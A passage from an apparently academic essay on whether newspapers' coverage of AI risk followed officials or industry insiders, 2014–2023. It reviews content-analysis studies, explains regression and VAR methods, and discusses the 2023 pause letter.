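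Most readers got the reassuring half of the White House's message. *White House* (Mlot, 2016), a PCMag story that Fox News carried, had a headline telling people not to worry about killer robots. *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report* (Conditt, 2016) stressed the administration's hopes for AI in health care, transport, education and policing, and repeated its estimate that general AI was decades away. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) told researchers that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation and had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators. President Obama joked in an interview with Wired that somebody ought to stay close to the power cord.

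A few specialists objected. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the report underestimated AI's impact and so made weak recommendations on transparency. No official as senior as the report's sponsors said anything similar in public. The officials had also taken their timescale from the consensus of experts in private companies, so the government was following insiders, the reverse of the order that the strict version expects.

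In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and asked them to regulate it before something went wrong. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, replied that policymakers don't typically get in front of entrepreneurs and innovators. Galanos traced the famous warnings into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, so officials did take notice, but they did so after the newspapers had and did not argue with each other about the warnings.

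### How often newspapers named the danger

The strict version predicts that if officials agreed superintelligence was remote, newspapers would leave extinction out or treat it as a joke. Two content analyses of American newspapers provide relevant evidence, though neither was designed to test this prediction.

The longer study, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), covers more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". For each paragraph, three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated how far it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One listed concern was "loss of control", a worry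 that Horvitz's own panel had helped to put on the front page. The example given was Skynet, from the Terminator films.

Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a concern before it counted. They tested the thresholds on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading the ticked paragraphs themselves. When they required two votes, every paragraph they kept was correct, but they missed 41 per cent of the genuine ones. When they required one, they kept all the genuine ones, but about a fifth of the paragraphs they kept were wrong. They chose one vote because many concerns were rare.

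Even with that generous rule, loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years. If the error rate for military uses also applied here, fewer than 190 of those mentions would actually be about loss of control. Still, the share of AI articles that mentioned it had more than tripled since the 1980s, and "doomsday" was among the subjects most closely linked with AI in the Times between 2010 and 2015. The number of AI articles had also multiplied since late 2009, so readers were exposed to the idea much more often.

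The rise began before Hawking and Musk spoke up and while officials were silent, which is evidence against the strict version. This evidence is limited because the workers recorded only whether a concern was present, so a columnist's joke about Skynet could have been counted the same as a serious report. The data are also yearly, so they can't show how the January 2015 letter affected later coverage. Fast and Horvitz found the same upward trend in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the newspaper may have been following its readers as much as any elite.

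In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) came closer to the question of credibility because they scored how specifically each article discussed a risk. They searched for "artificial intelligence" in The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Post from January 2009 to 16 September 2018, and drew a random sample of 399 articles in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. They report finding 2,485 articles, but the counts for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 is exactly the count for the Los Angeles Times, so the total probably includes that newspaper twice. On the corrected total, two-thirds of the articles came from The New York Times, so the research is closer to a second study of that newspaper than to a survey of five.

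Of the 399 articles in the sample, 47.6 per cent discussed at least one risk and 52.9 per cent at least one benefit. A threat of some kind was the main topic of 34 articles. The most common risks were the shortcomings of the technology, lost jobs and threats to privacy. Newspapers described these, along with misuse and ethical problems, more concretely than any benefit. They were vaguest about threats to human existence, runaway systems and unforeseeable dangers.

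The vagueness is roughly what one would expect if reporters were repeating a famous person's alarm without looking into it. They also had less to be specific about than with job losses, since many people had lost jobs but no superintelligence had killed anyone. The scores for these rare subjects are uncertain in any case. Three graduate students coded the articles and reached an average agreement of 0.8 on Perreault and Leigh's formula, which assumes that coders who guess would choose every category equally often. On a yes-or-no question, two coders who each marked "yes" on a random 7 per cent of articles would score about 0.86 on this formula, but about zero on Krippendorff's alpha.

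The sample also shows how late AI became a common news topic. The yearly percentages imply that 43 of the 399 articles date from before 2015, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016, 123 from 2017 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. CAIS's *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, an overview from a German institute for internet research, likewise describes AI as a niche news topic until the middle of the decade. The 24 articles from 2015 are too few to show much about coverage in the year of the open letter.

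The clearest change came in 2018, when ethics came up in about 38 of 142 articles (26.8 per cent), compared with about 10 of 123 (8.1 per cent) in 2017. Several events that spring could explain the rise. In April thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. This was the kind of insider dispute that the broad version requires. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data also broke that spring, and a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chuan and colleagues did not sort the articles by what had prompted them, and they noted that most raised ethical questions only in passing.

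Politics and policy also came up more often, rising from 22.4 per cent of articles in 2016 to 37.3 per cent in 2018. Reporters quoted government sources more from 2015 on, though still rarely. Yearly totals can't show whether the change began with politicians or newspapers.

### Whom reporters quoted

News articles cited people from companies most often. Chuan and colleagues found at least one business source in 64.7 per cent of articles, a scientist in 29.1 per cent and a non-scientific expert, such as a scholar of ethics, in 23.6 per cent.

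J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen had found much the same in Britain the year before, in the Reuters Institute factsheet on eight months of reporting by six outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Of the distinct people quoted, 33 per cent came from industry and about 17 per cent from universities. Industry supplied six times as many sources as government, so officials made up between 5 and 6 per cent. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gives the 33 per cent as a share of articles, but the factsheet counts sources. The American study would count a story quoting four executives and one professor once for business, while the British study would count four industry sources out of five. The American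 64.7 per cent and the British 33 per cent could therefore describe newspapers with very similar habits.

Officials therefore had only a minor presence in the coverage at a time when Bennett's theory predicts they would have set the terms. In the contra debate, American government sources had supplied about two-thirds of the opinions in the Times. Perhaps officials had little to say about AI, or reporters did not ask. The White House report suggests the first explanation, at least until 2016.

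Coverage that relied on industry could still be alarming, because Musk, an industry executive, gave the loudest warnings of doom. He came up in 12 per cent of the British articles. Some of those will have been about Tesla or his other ventures, but the figure shows how a warning about extinction could appear in coverage that was otherwise about products. The factsheet's main criticism was that journalists and commentators rarely asked whether AI was the best answer to the problem a company proposed to solve, and often ignored existing debates about its effects. Left-leaning outlets did, however, write more about discrimination, bias and privacy, and right-leaning ones more about economics and geopolitics.

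Academics might have given the coverage some independence from industry, so in 2019 the Reuters Institute studied which of them appeared in the news. Its *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted mentions of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, according to Google Scholar, in 34 British and 80 American outlets from 1980 to September 2019. In each country, the ten most mentioned scholars received more than 70 per cent of the mentions, and more than half of the 150 received none. Scholars with an industry affiliation made up 16 per cent of the 300 and had only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations, but they received 64.8 per cent of the mentions.

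The researchers also fitted a statistical model that took account of citations, length of career, field and gender. They estimated that scholars with industry ties were mentioned about 35 times as often in Britain and 21 times as often in the United States, with a large margin of error. They found no relation between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often reporters mentioned them, so reporters were not simply finding the most respected scientists.

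The cause of the gap is uncertain. One British technology journalist received at least one email a day that mentioned AI, and large companies have press offices that most universities cannot match. Other journalists described returning to people who had given them good quotes before, or reusing quotes from other outlets. But companies were also hiring academics who were already famous, so in those cases the publicity came before the job. The study compared whether a scholar had an industry tie with mentions going back to 1980, so it cannot show which came first. It also counted names without recording opinions, so an affiliated professor may have been warning about AI. Two of the twelve scholars with more than 30 mentions were philosophers.

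The evidence on tone does not support the belief of many AI researchers that the press was against them. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the coverage "sensationalised crap" in The Guardian, and Nielsen writes that people in the industry privately complained to him about an obsession with killer robots. But Fast and Horvitz counted two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over thirty years. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal ran sentiment software over news stories from 1956 to 2018 and found no negative bias. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) groups their result with two other studies that found mostly positive coverage. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that economic framing prevailed, though the studies concentrated on Western outlets, especially in the United States and Britain. In Canada, Nielsen reports, a research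 team found very few critical voices in the established media.

All of this concerns tone. The best evidence of a narrow range is the British finding that reporters left out some debates. The researchers based that finding on their reading of the articles and did not count the positions in them.

### "Indexed" to industry

Years later Nielsen wrote that nearly 60 per cent of the articles in the British study had been "indexed to industry products, initiatives, or announcements". The factsheet by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen had said "pegged", from the journalists' term for the occasion for a story, so the figure describes why editors ran a story on a particular day. The study did not measure whether companies had replaced officials in setting the limits of debate, though "indexed" might suggest that to a reader who knows Bennett's work.

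Bennett's indexing concerns the next step, when the reporter decides whose opinions to include. Suppose a company launches software that reads faces, and a newspaper covers the launch by quoting the chief executive, a civil liberties lawyer who wants the product banned and a professor who thinks it does not work. The story is pegged to industry, so it would fall within Nielsen's 60 per cent. If nobody in government or the industry shares the lawyer's view, the story also breaks the limits standard. A story about a court ruling that quotes only officials would fall outside the 60 per cent but meet the limits standard.

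A test of whether companies set the range would need to compare the positions in print with those that people inside the companies held at the time. On extinction, it would support the broad version, since Musk and Zuckerberg, who disagreed about the risk, were both in the industry. The comparison would be more interesting for a demand that few executives supported, such as a ban on some use of AI.

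The democratic defence of indexing doesn't apply to chief executives, because nobody elected them. The only justification left for indexing coverage to their views is their power over the outcome.

### Stories that reporters and accidents began

Some of the most influential AI stories of these years started outside companies. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, risk-scoring software used in American courts. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants.

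Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. In a made-up example, one group of 100 people includes 50 future reoffenders and another group of 100 includes 20. The software flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 do, so a flag is correct 60 per cent of the time in both groups. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40 per cent) and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent). Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score can be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates.

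Officials had started the argument over risk scores before ProPublica added numbers to it, so the investigation is not a clear exception to either version, even though reporters found the evidence themselves. In August 2014 Eric Holder, then attorney general, publicly warned that the scores might worsen racial disparities in sentencing and asked the federal Sentencing Commission to study them. States were still adopting them, and members of Congress were proposing to use them in federal prisons. The White House also published a report on big data and civil rights in May 2016, shortly before the investigation appeared.

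The investigation turned a dispute that had belonged to criminal justice into a standard example of the dangers of AI. The following month the researcher Kate Crawford cited the case in an opinion piece in the Times, arguing that fear of superintelligence distracted from discrimination already under way. Fast and Horvitz also mentioned it in their paper that year. Content analyses tend to miss such stories early on. The sample that Chuan and colleagues drew, for example, would not have included an article about "risk scores" or "algorithms" that never used the words "artificial intelligence".

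On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel as a backup. For a few days, officials had no settled account of the crash. The local police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle the next day that any driver would have struggled to avoid the collision. After the police released video from the car, independent experts told reporters that its sensors ought to have detected her in the dark. In May, federal investigators reported that the sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving.

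Before there was a settled official explanation, the press gave credible space to critics who contradicted the officials on the scene. Livingston and Bennett's random sample of single days of CNN coverage could not have shown this. But officials already disagreed on the wider question of whether companies should test such cars on public roads at all. In December 2016 California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit, and Ducey had welcomed them to Arizona. In early 2018 Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein, were holding up a bill on self-driving cars because they thought it unsafe. Eight days after the crash Ducey suspended Uber's tests. The Senate never passed the bill.

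## Congress and The New York Times on AI, 2017 to 2019: which moved first

Chuan and colleagues found that American newspapers raised the ethics of AI far more often in 2018 than in 2017, but their yearly totals could not show whether politicians or reporters raised the subject first. The political scientist Daniel Schiff used weekly counts in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), which compares what members of Congress, ordinary Twitter users and The New York Times published about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. He mainly wanted to know whether the public influences Congress, and he included the newspaper largely as a stand-in for public opinion, but his results also bear on whether Congress or the Times moved first.

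### Tweets, articles and word lists

Schiff collected 4,895,518 tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 Times articles containing the words "artificial intelligence". He measured Congress's attention from its members' own tweets, which avoided a weakness of Bennett's contra study, where both Congress and the press were measured from the Times. The congressional set is small, though. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets in those three years, so roughly one in 750 was about AI, and fewer than half of the members ever mentioned it.

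He then sorted the messages by whether they framed AI as an ethical problem, a source of innovation and growth, or a competition with rivals such as China. He listed words for each frame and counted a message under a frame if it contained any of that frame's words, so one message can fall under all three. The ethics list includes "privacy", "bias" and "discrimination", but also "safe", "fear", "threat" and "democracy", so stories about biased hiring software and human extinction would both count as ethics.

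The search terms were broader for Congress than for the newspaper. A senator's tweet about "autonomous vehicles" after the Uber crash in Tempe would count as a message about AI, but a Times report on the crash would count only if it used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Schiff checked his frames by hand on 1,000 congressional tweets, where the ethics list had an F1 score of 0.92. He did not check them on the Times articles because those were secondary to his question.

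The paper's weekly averages don't match its totals. The 5,773 articles come to about 37 a week, but the average in the statistical results is 18.56. For Congress, the total comes to about 9.4 messages a week, but the average in the results is 6.66. Schiff may have run his models on a smaller set than the one he counted. The results could still be right, but the percentages below are relative to the lower averages.

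### Busy weeks in Congress and at the Times

Attention to AI grew over these three years, and any two growing series look related even if neither affects the other. The number of rental scooters in American cities grew too. Busy weeks also tend to follow busy weeks, so 156 weeks of data contain fewer than 156 independent pieces of evidence. Schiff handled both problems with a regression that has ARIMA errors (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average):

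y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

Here x could be the number of Times articles in a given week, y the number of congressional messages in the same week, and ε whatever the articles leave unexplained. An ordinary regression assumes that one week's ε is unrelated to the next week's, while the ARIMA part models how they are related. In the version Schiff used most, he worked with each week's change from the week before, which removes steady growth, and corrected for part of the previous week's prediction error. β₁ then shows whether Congress sends more AI messages than usual in a week when the Times prints more AI articles than usual.

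Schiff reported the effect of a rise of one standard deviation, which measures how far a typical week lies from the average. The p-value in brackets is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Frame | Congressional messages when the Times publishes more | Times articles when Congress sends more |
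|---|---|---|
| All AI | +13.1% (0.024) | +8.5% (0.010) |
| Ethics | +13.6% (0.079) | +6.1% (0.119) |
| Innovation | +18.0% (0.012) | +9.0% (0.003) |
| Competition | +3.7% (0.736) | +1.2% (0.740) |

The effects are small in absolute terms. The 13.1 per cent amounts to less than one extra congressional message a week, and the 8.5 per cent to about one and a half extra articles. They are probably not due to chance, because eight of the 24 tests of this kind that Schiff ran across Congress, the Times and the public had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. The innovation row adds little to the row for all AI, since about 95 per cent of the Times articles in the models contained an innovation word, such as "business", "change" or "billion".

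The gap between 13.1 and 8.5 could arise simply because Congress's weekly message count fluctuates more than that of the Times, so the figures can't show that the Times influenced Congress more than the reverse. The correlation between two series within the same week is the same in both directions. Suppose it is 0.2, and that Congress's weekly count typically varies by 65 per cent of its average and the Times's by 42 per cent. Multiplying the correlation by each percentage gives 13 per cent for Congress and about 8.4 per cent for the Times, although neither has led the other.

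For the ethics frame, which is the closest to AI's dangers, neither the effect of Times coverage on Congress nor the reverse is statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that there was no link. The estimated effect on Congress is as large as the one for AI in general, but much less certain because members sent only about two ethics messages a week. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 29 per cent more ethics messages from Congress in a week of heavy Times coverage, and from no effect to about 14 per cent more ethics articles in the other direction.

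### Does one predict the other?

To find out who leads, a researcher has to compare one week with the next. Schiff did this with vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from its own past and from the past of the others. With only Congress (C) and the newspaper (N), and only one week of history, the model would be:

Cₜ = a + b·Cₜ₋₁ + c·Nₜ₋₁ + error

Nₜ = d + e·Nₜ₋₁ + f·Cₜ₋₁ + error

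If c is above zero, heavy coverage last week predicts more messages from Congress this week, after allowing for how active Congress already was. If f is above zero, more messages from Congress last week likewise predict heavier newspaper coverage this week. Schiff's model also included the public and used the previous two weeks of data.

The individual coefficients in a VAR are hard to interpret, so researchers compute an impulse response, which traces the effects of an artificial jump in one series. Suppose, with invented values, that b = 0.3, c = 0.1, e = 0.5 and f = 0, and that the Times prints ten extra articles in one week. A week later, the Times prints five more articles than it otherwise would, and Congress sends one extra message. In the second week, Congress sends 0.8 extra messages, of which 0.3 carry over from its own activity and 0.5 come from the five articles. The cumulative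 impulse response adds up the extra messages, giving 1.8 after two weeks.

In Schiff's real data, a jump in Times coverage was followed by somewhat more messages from Congress, but the margin of error included zero. He estimated that the media accounted for 4 to 5 per cent of the variation in Congress's AI messages, and the public for 9 to 10 per cent. Congress and the public together accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in Times coverage. These estimates are slight evidence that the newspaper led Congress, if either led the other.

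But the lead is doubtful. When Schiff used only earlier weeks in his regressions, the effects shrank and lost significance, so almost all of the link is within the same week. The impulse responses he used also require a decision about how to attribute movement that the series share within a week. The standard technique ranks the series in advance and credits that movement to the higher-ranked one. When most of the link is within the week, the ranking can determine which series appears to lead.

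An outside event could also have moved both. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union announced that Amazon's face-recognition software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Within days, the Times covered the test and several members complained to Amazon. Schiff acknowledged that his method leaves out such events, but thought it plausible that few outside influences reach politicians or the public except through the media and one another. That seems too optimistic for AI, where so much of the news starts with companies, campaigners and accidents.

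### The rise of the ethics words

In Schiff's data, about 70 per cent of the Times's AI articles contained an ethics word in 2017, and more than 90 per cent did by the end of 2019. The change in Congress was larger, with the share of AI messages containing such a word rising from almost nothing to about half. The Times appears to have been writing about the ethics of AI in most of its AI articles when members of Congress rarely mentioned it.

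Most of that head start may come from the length of the articles. Suppose any passage as long as a tweet has a 5 per cent chance of containing one of the listed words. An article 25 times as long then has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁵). If the chance per passage rises to 10 per cent, the article's chance rises to 93 per cent. These chances are invented, but they reproduce the Times's rise almost exactly. Because one listed word is enough to count an article, a 70 per cent share doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the articles discussed an ethical problem. The change in the share is safer evidence than its level, and the share rose for both Congress and the Times.

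Schiff's counts also measure the amount of coverage, not its range, because a listed word doesn't show which position a text takes. "We must not let fear hold back American AI" and "Americans are right to fear AI" would both count as ethics, and so would an article that used "threat" only to describe a rival company.

This study therefore gives the strict version little support but does not refute it. Schiff found no sign that Congress's messages led the newspaper's articles. But he counted how much members of Congress tweeted, which doesn't show how much they disagreed. A week in which fifty members agreed about China would look busier than one in which two senators argued over extinction. He also left out the White House and the federal agencies. There may have been little disagreement for the press to follow, since *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes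 early AI policymaking in the United States as having appeared bipartisan. A proper test would have to show whether newspapers widened their coverage even when officials largely agreed.

### Officials and insiders after 2019

In a fuller test covering 2020 to 2026, researchers would list positions before looking at any coverage. The list might include the views that government should license the largest AI models, that companies should stop training more powerful ones, and that AI could cause human extinction. For each position, the researchers would record the dates when officials first disagreed about it in public, when insiders first did, and when a leading newspaper first reported it as credible.

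Hearings are a better source for officials' views than tweets, because members have room to give reasons. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, assembled records of 32,697 congressional hearings between January 1997 and January 2024, with lists of the members and witnesses. To code positions instead of subjects, they hand-labelled 1,000 sentences from the House Energy and Commerce Committee as favouring fossil fuels, opposing them or doing neither, and trained language models to label the rest. Researchers could code positions on licensing AI models in the same way. Because official transcripts can take months or years to appear, they would have to date each statement by its hearing and use video for the most recent ones.

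Hearings also mix officials with industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. By her count, ten of sixteen participants represented the technology industry, although she elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21. She argues that senators adopted ways of thinking about AI that companies had supplied, but in one of her own examples a senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive William Dally used the same image at the third. Booker may have picked up the phrase from industry elsewhere, but only a dated record that names each speaker can show who used it first in the hearings.

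Other official statements would fill the gaps. For the executive branch, a researcher could extend the collection in Schiff's *Looking through a policy window*, which analysed 63 federal policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. For Congress, a forum post, *What Washington Says About AGI*, describes a first attempt at covering every member. Its author spent a few hundred dollars having one language model search for each member's statements on AI and another score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) and existential risk. The first model found nothing substantial for 151 members, and the author judged that about twenty took AGI seriously. The result is a single snapshot, so a researcher studying timing would have to add a date to every quotation. They would also need to prefer speeches and press releases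 to news reports, so that the record of officials did not again depend on the press.

Insiders should be recorded separately from officials because they can act first and prompt officials to follow. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report from 10 September that his resignation had largely prompted a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. A study that grouped researchers and senators together as "elites", or counted both by month, would not show that the resignation came before the bill, and could credit the senators with acting first.

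The closest thing to a separate count is *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), which classified 74 opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published up to October 2023, by who wrote them and what kind of risk they argued about. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Eleven articles argued about long-term risk, a category that included threats to humanity's existence, and no politician wrote any of them. Academics wrote eight, someone from industry wrote one, and academics and industry authors wrote two together.

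In Sweden, extinction reached the opinion pages without a politician arguing for it there. This counts somewhat against the strict version, but opinion pages exist partly to print outsiders, and Swedish politicians could have raised the subject elsewhere. The writers were also a narrow group. None of the articles by computer scientists dealt with long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of the eleven. Most of these academics would not count as AI insiders by the definition used here. Bruinsma and colleagues had only one of their three coders code each article, so they could not measure agreement between coders.

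### Coding positions in the news

Newer studies analyse news articles in more detail than a word list allows, but they still do not identify the positions the articles present. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, took articles from twelve English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024 and had two language models state the moral of each story. North American articles about AI carried a cautionary moral more often than those from China, India or the Middle East. Yet they estimated that 33.1 per cent of the North American AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 40.8 per cent of the same newspapers' articles on other subjects. Without that comparison, the usual negativity of North American news would have looked like a particular worry about AI. A test of the range of views in AI coverage needs a similar control, such as coverage of another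 new technology, in case newspapers began quoting more kinds of critics on every subject.

Bennett's theory concerns the views of the people quoted in a story, but a moral describes the story as a whole. Coding headlines raises the same problem. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines, cites a Le Parisien headline containing a politician's phrase about a "sense of submersion" by migrants. The headline was coded as presenting migrants as a threat, although it reported that another politician felt uncomfortable with the phrase. A headline such as "Minister mocks fears of AI takeover" would be miscoded in the same way. Coders would therefore have to record each position with its speaker, and note whether the reporter gave the speaker's reasons or only the speaker's alarm.

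They would also need every article, because a sample could miss the one in which a position first appears. If a position appears in a newspaper once a month, a study that samples one article in ten will detect it about nine months late on average. Factiva, the commercial archive Piper and Pearman used, would avoid much of the trouble Allaham and colleagues had with paywalls and dead links.

Small errors matter much more when dating a first appearance than when calculating an average. If a newspaper prints 20,000 articles on AI before one treats a halt to AI development as credible, and a model wrongly flags one article in 200, the model will report about 100 false appearances before the true one. A person would have to read the flagged articles in order until reaching a real one, and a second person should do the same independently. Someone should also read a random sample of unflagged articles,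 because if the model missed the real first appearance, the newspaper would look slower than it was.

Human coders are still needed when a study uses several models, because models that make the same mistakes will agree with one another more than they agree with people. The French audit used three models and compared how often they agreed with each other with how often they agreed with human coders. In Piper and Pearman's study, the two models ranked the keywords quite differently, with an overlap of 0.32 among the top ten on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Human raters still found 96 per cent of one model's keywords and 82 per cent of the other's at least moderately relevant, so a check that asks only whether a label is reasonable can be lenient.

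### Timing by the day

Schiff grouped his data by week partly because Congress's messages were too sparse to analyse by day, at 1,477 over three years, or little more than one a day. A vector autoregression on first appearances of positions would work even less well, since on most days no position would appear for the first time. It makes more sense to take each position separately, find the day the newspaper first reported it as credible, and look back to see whether officials or insiders had already disagreed about it. Repeating the search from randomly chosen days would show how often a disagreement turns up by chance.

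The Times often publishes an article online the evening before it appears in print, so an archive that stores the print date can make the article seem to come a day after a senator's response to it. When an insider spoke through a newspaper, the researchers would record a tie unless they could find out who approached whom. A fourth record should list accidents, leaks, hacks and product launches that could have prompted both the officials' argument and the new coverage.

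## ChatGPT and the extinction warnings, 2020 to 2023

In the year before ChatGPT's release, the leading American newspapers hardly mentioned the idea that AI might destroy humanity. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few raised a threat to human existence, and only five raised the fear of mass unemployment. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and writers who used them tended to be criticising exaggerated claims. The most common complaint, in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Power, regulation and oversight came up in 27 per cent, and bias and inequality in 25 per cent. The three coders generally agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha above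 0.80), so these figures are more reliable than most in this field.

Insiders still argued about AI in public, but mostly about more immediate dangers. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told The Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. A Post columnist wondered whether people had "spawned something we cannot govern". Two days later the Post published an article in which Gebru and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell blamed companies for misleading the public about what such products were.

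Reporters cited someone from a company in 155 of the 208 articles, a politician or government source in 35, a former company employee in 32 and an activist in eight. Of the articles that cited officials, 63 per cent dwelt mainly on AI's downsides, compared with 30 per cent of those that cited companies. Officials may have been more critical of AI than executives were, or reporters may have been more likely to call politicians about problems and companies about product launches.

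This baseline fits the strict version of the claim about AI coverage, since officials and newspapers both said little about extinction. It also shows that a public dispute among insiders is not enough to keep a position in the news. Musk and Zuckerberg never settled their 2017 quarrel about doomsday, but by 2021 the three newspapers had largely lost interest in the subject. Coverage in 2023 therefore partly revived an older story from when Hawking and Musk gave their warnings.

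### Six months either side of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analyses 5,846 articles published in the six months before the launch and the six months after it. They came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

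Software then labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the situations their words describe, which linguists call semantic frames. The word "warn", for example, indicates a warning frame, which includes a speaker and a topic. The share of articles containing at least one frame that the researchers connected with danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent afterwards.

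That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average article also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times instead of 8.8. If every mention had the same chance of appearing beside a danger word, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share of articles with at least one such mention from 37.7 to about 47 per cent. The danger frames' share of all frames is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how often an article mentions AI. It rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, and the share for warnings roughly tripled.

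The researchers also had two people read 400 sentences containing danger frames, half from each period. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud and cheating in exams, but broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent.

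Some of this shift reflects a change in which outlets wrote about AI. Only about 1 per cent of Fox News's articles in the collection came from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had published very little by then, so the two halves of the year cover partly different outlets. The collection also leaves out The New York Times and The Washington Post because they charge for access, though Bennett's theory is mainly about such papers.

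Ryazanov and colleagues also found that words for leaders became more common, which they take as a sign that executives, heads of government and lawmakers played a larger part in the coverage. That would fit Bennett's theory, but its strict and broad versions differ on which leaders count, and the finding can't distinguish between them because the category includes both chief executives and presidents. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the most famous extinction warning, so nearly all of the alarm it records came before that warning.

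### The pause letter

Extinction reached the opinion pages before anyone organised a petition about it. On 12 March 2023 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, and on 24 March the historian Yuval Noah Harari in the same paper, told readers that a large number of AI experts feared an existential catastrophe. Bruinsma and colleagues mention both articles as though they followed the pause letter that became public on 29 March, but their own footnotes date both earlier. In Sweden, Göteborgs-Posten printed an article on 18 February accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it ran another whose headline, in English, would be "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of its authors was Moa Johansson, a computer scientist who later worked on the Swedish study. (A colleague coded her article.)

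The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which was also behind the open letter of 2015. It went much further than the earlier one, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the textbook author Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI.

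Insiders criticized the letter for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who had shared the award with Bengio and was chief AI scientist at Meta, refused to sign. Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors replied that companies were already causing harm by exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and that speculation about future minds distracted from this harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too weak. He wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down the training of large models indefinitely.

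According to Nerlich, the Financial Times described the letter's signatories on 1 April as "more than a thousand eminent individuals". So within three days of the letter's release, a leading newspaper was treating a halt to AI development as a position that serious people held.

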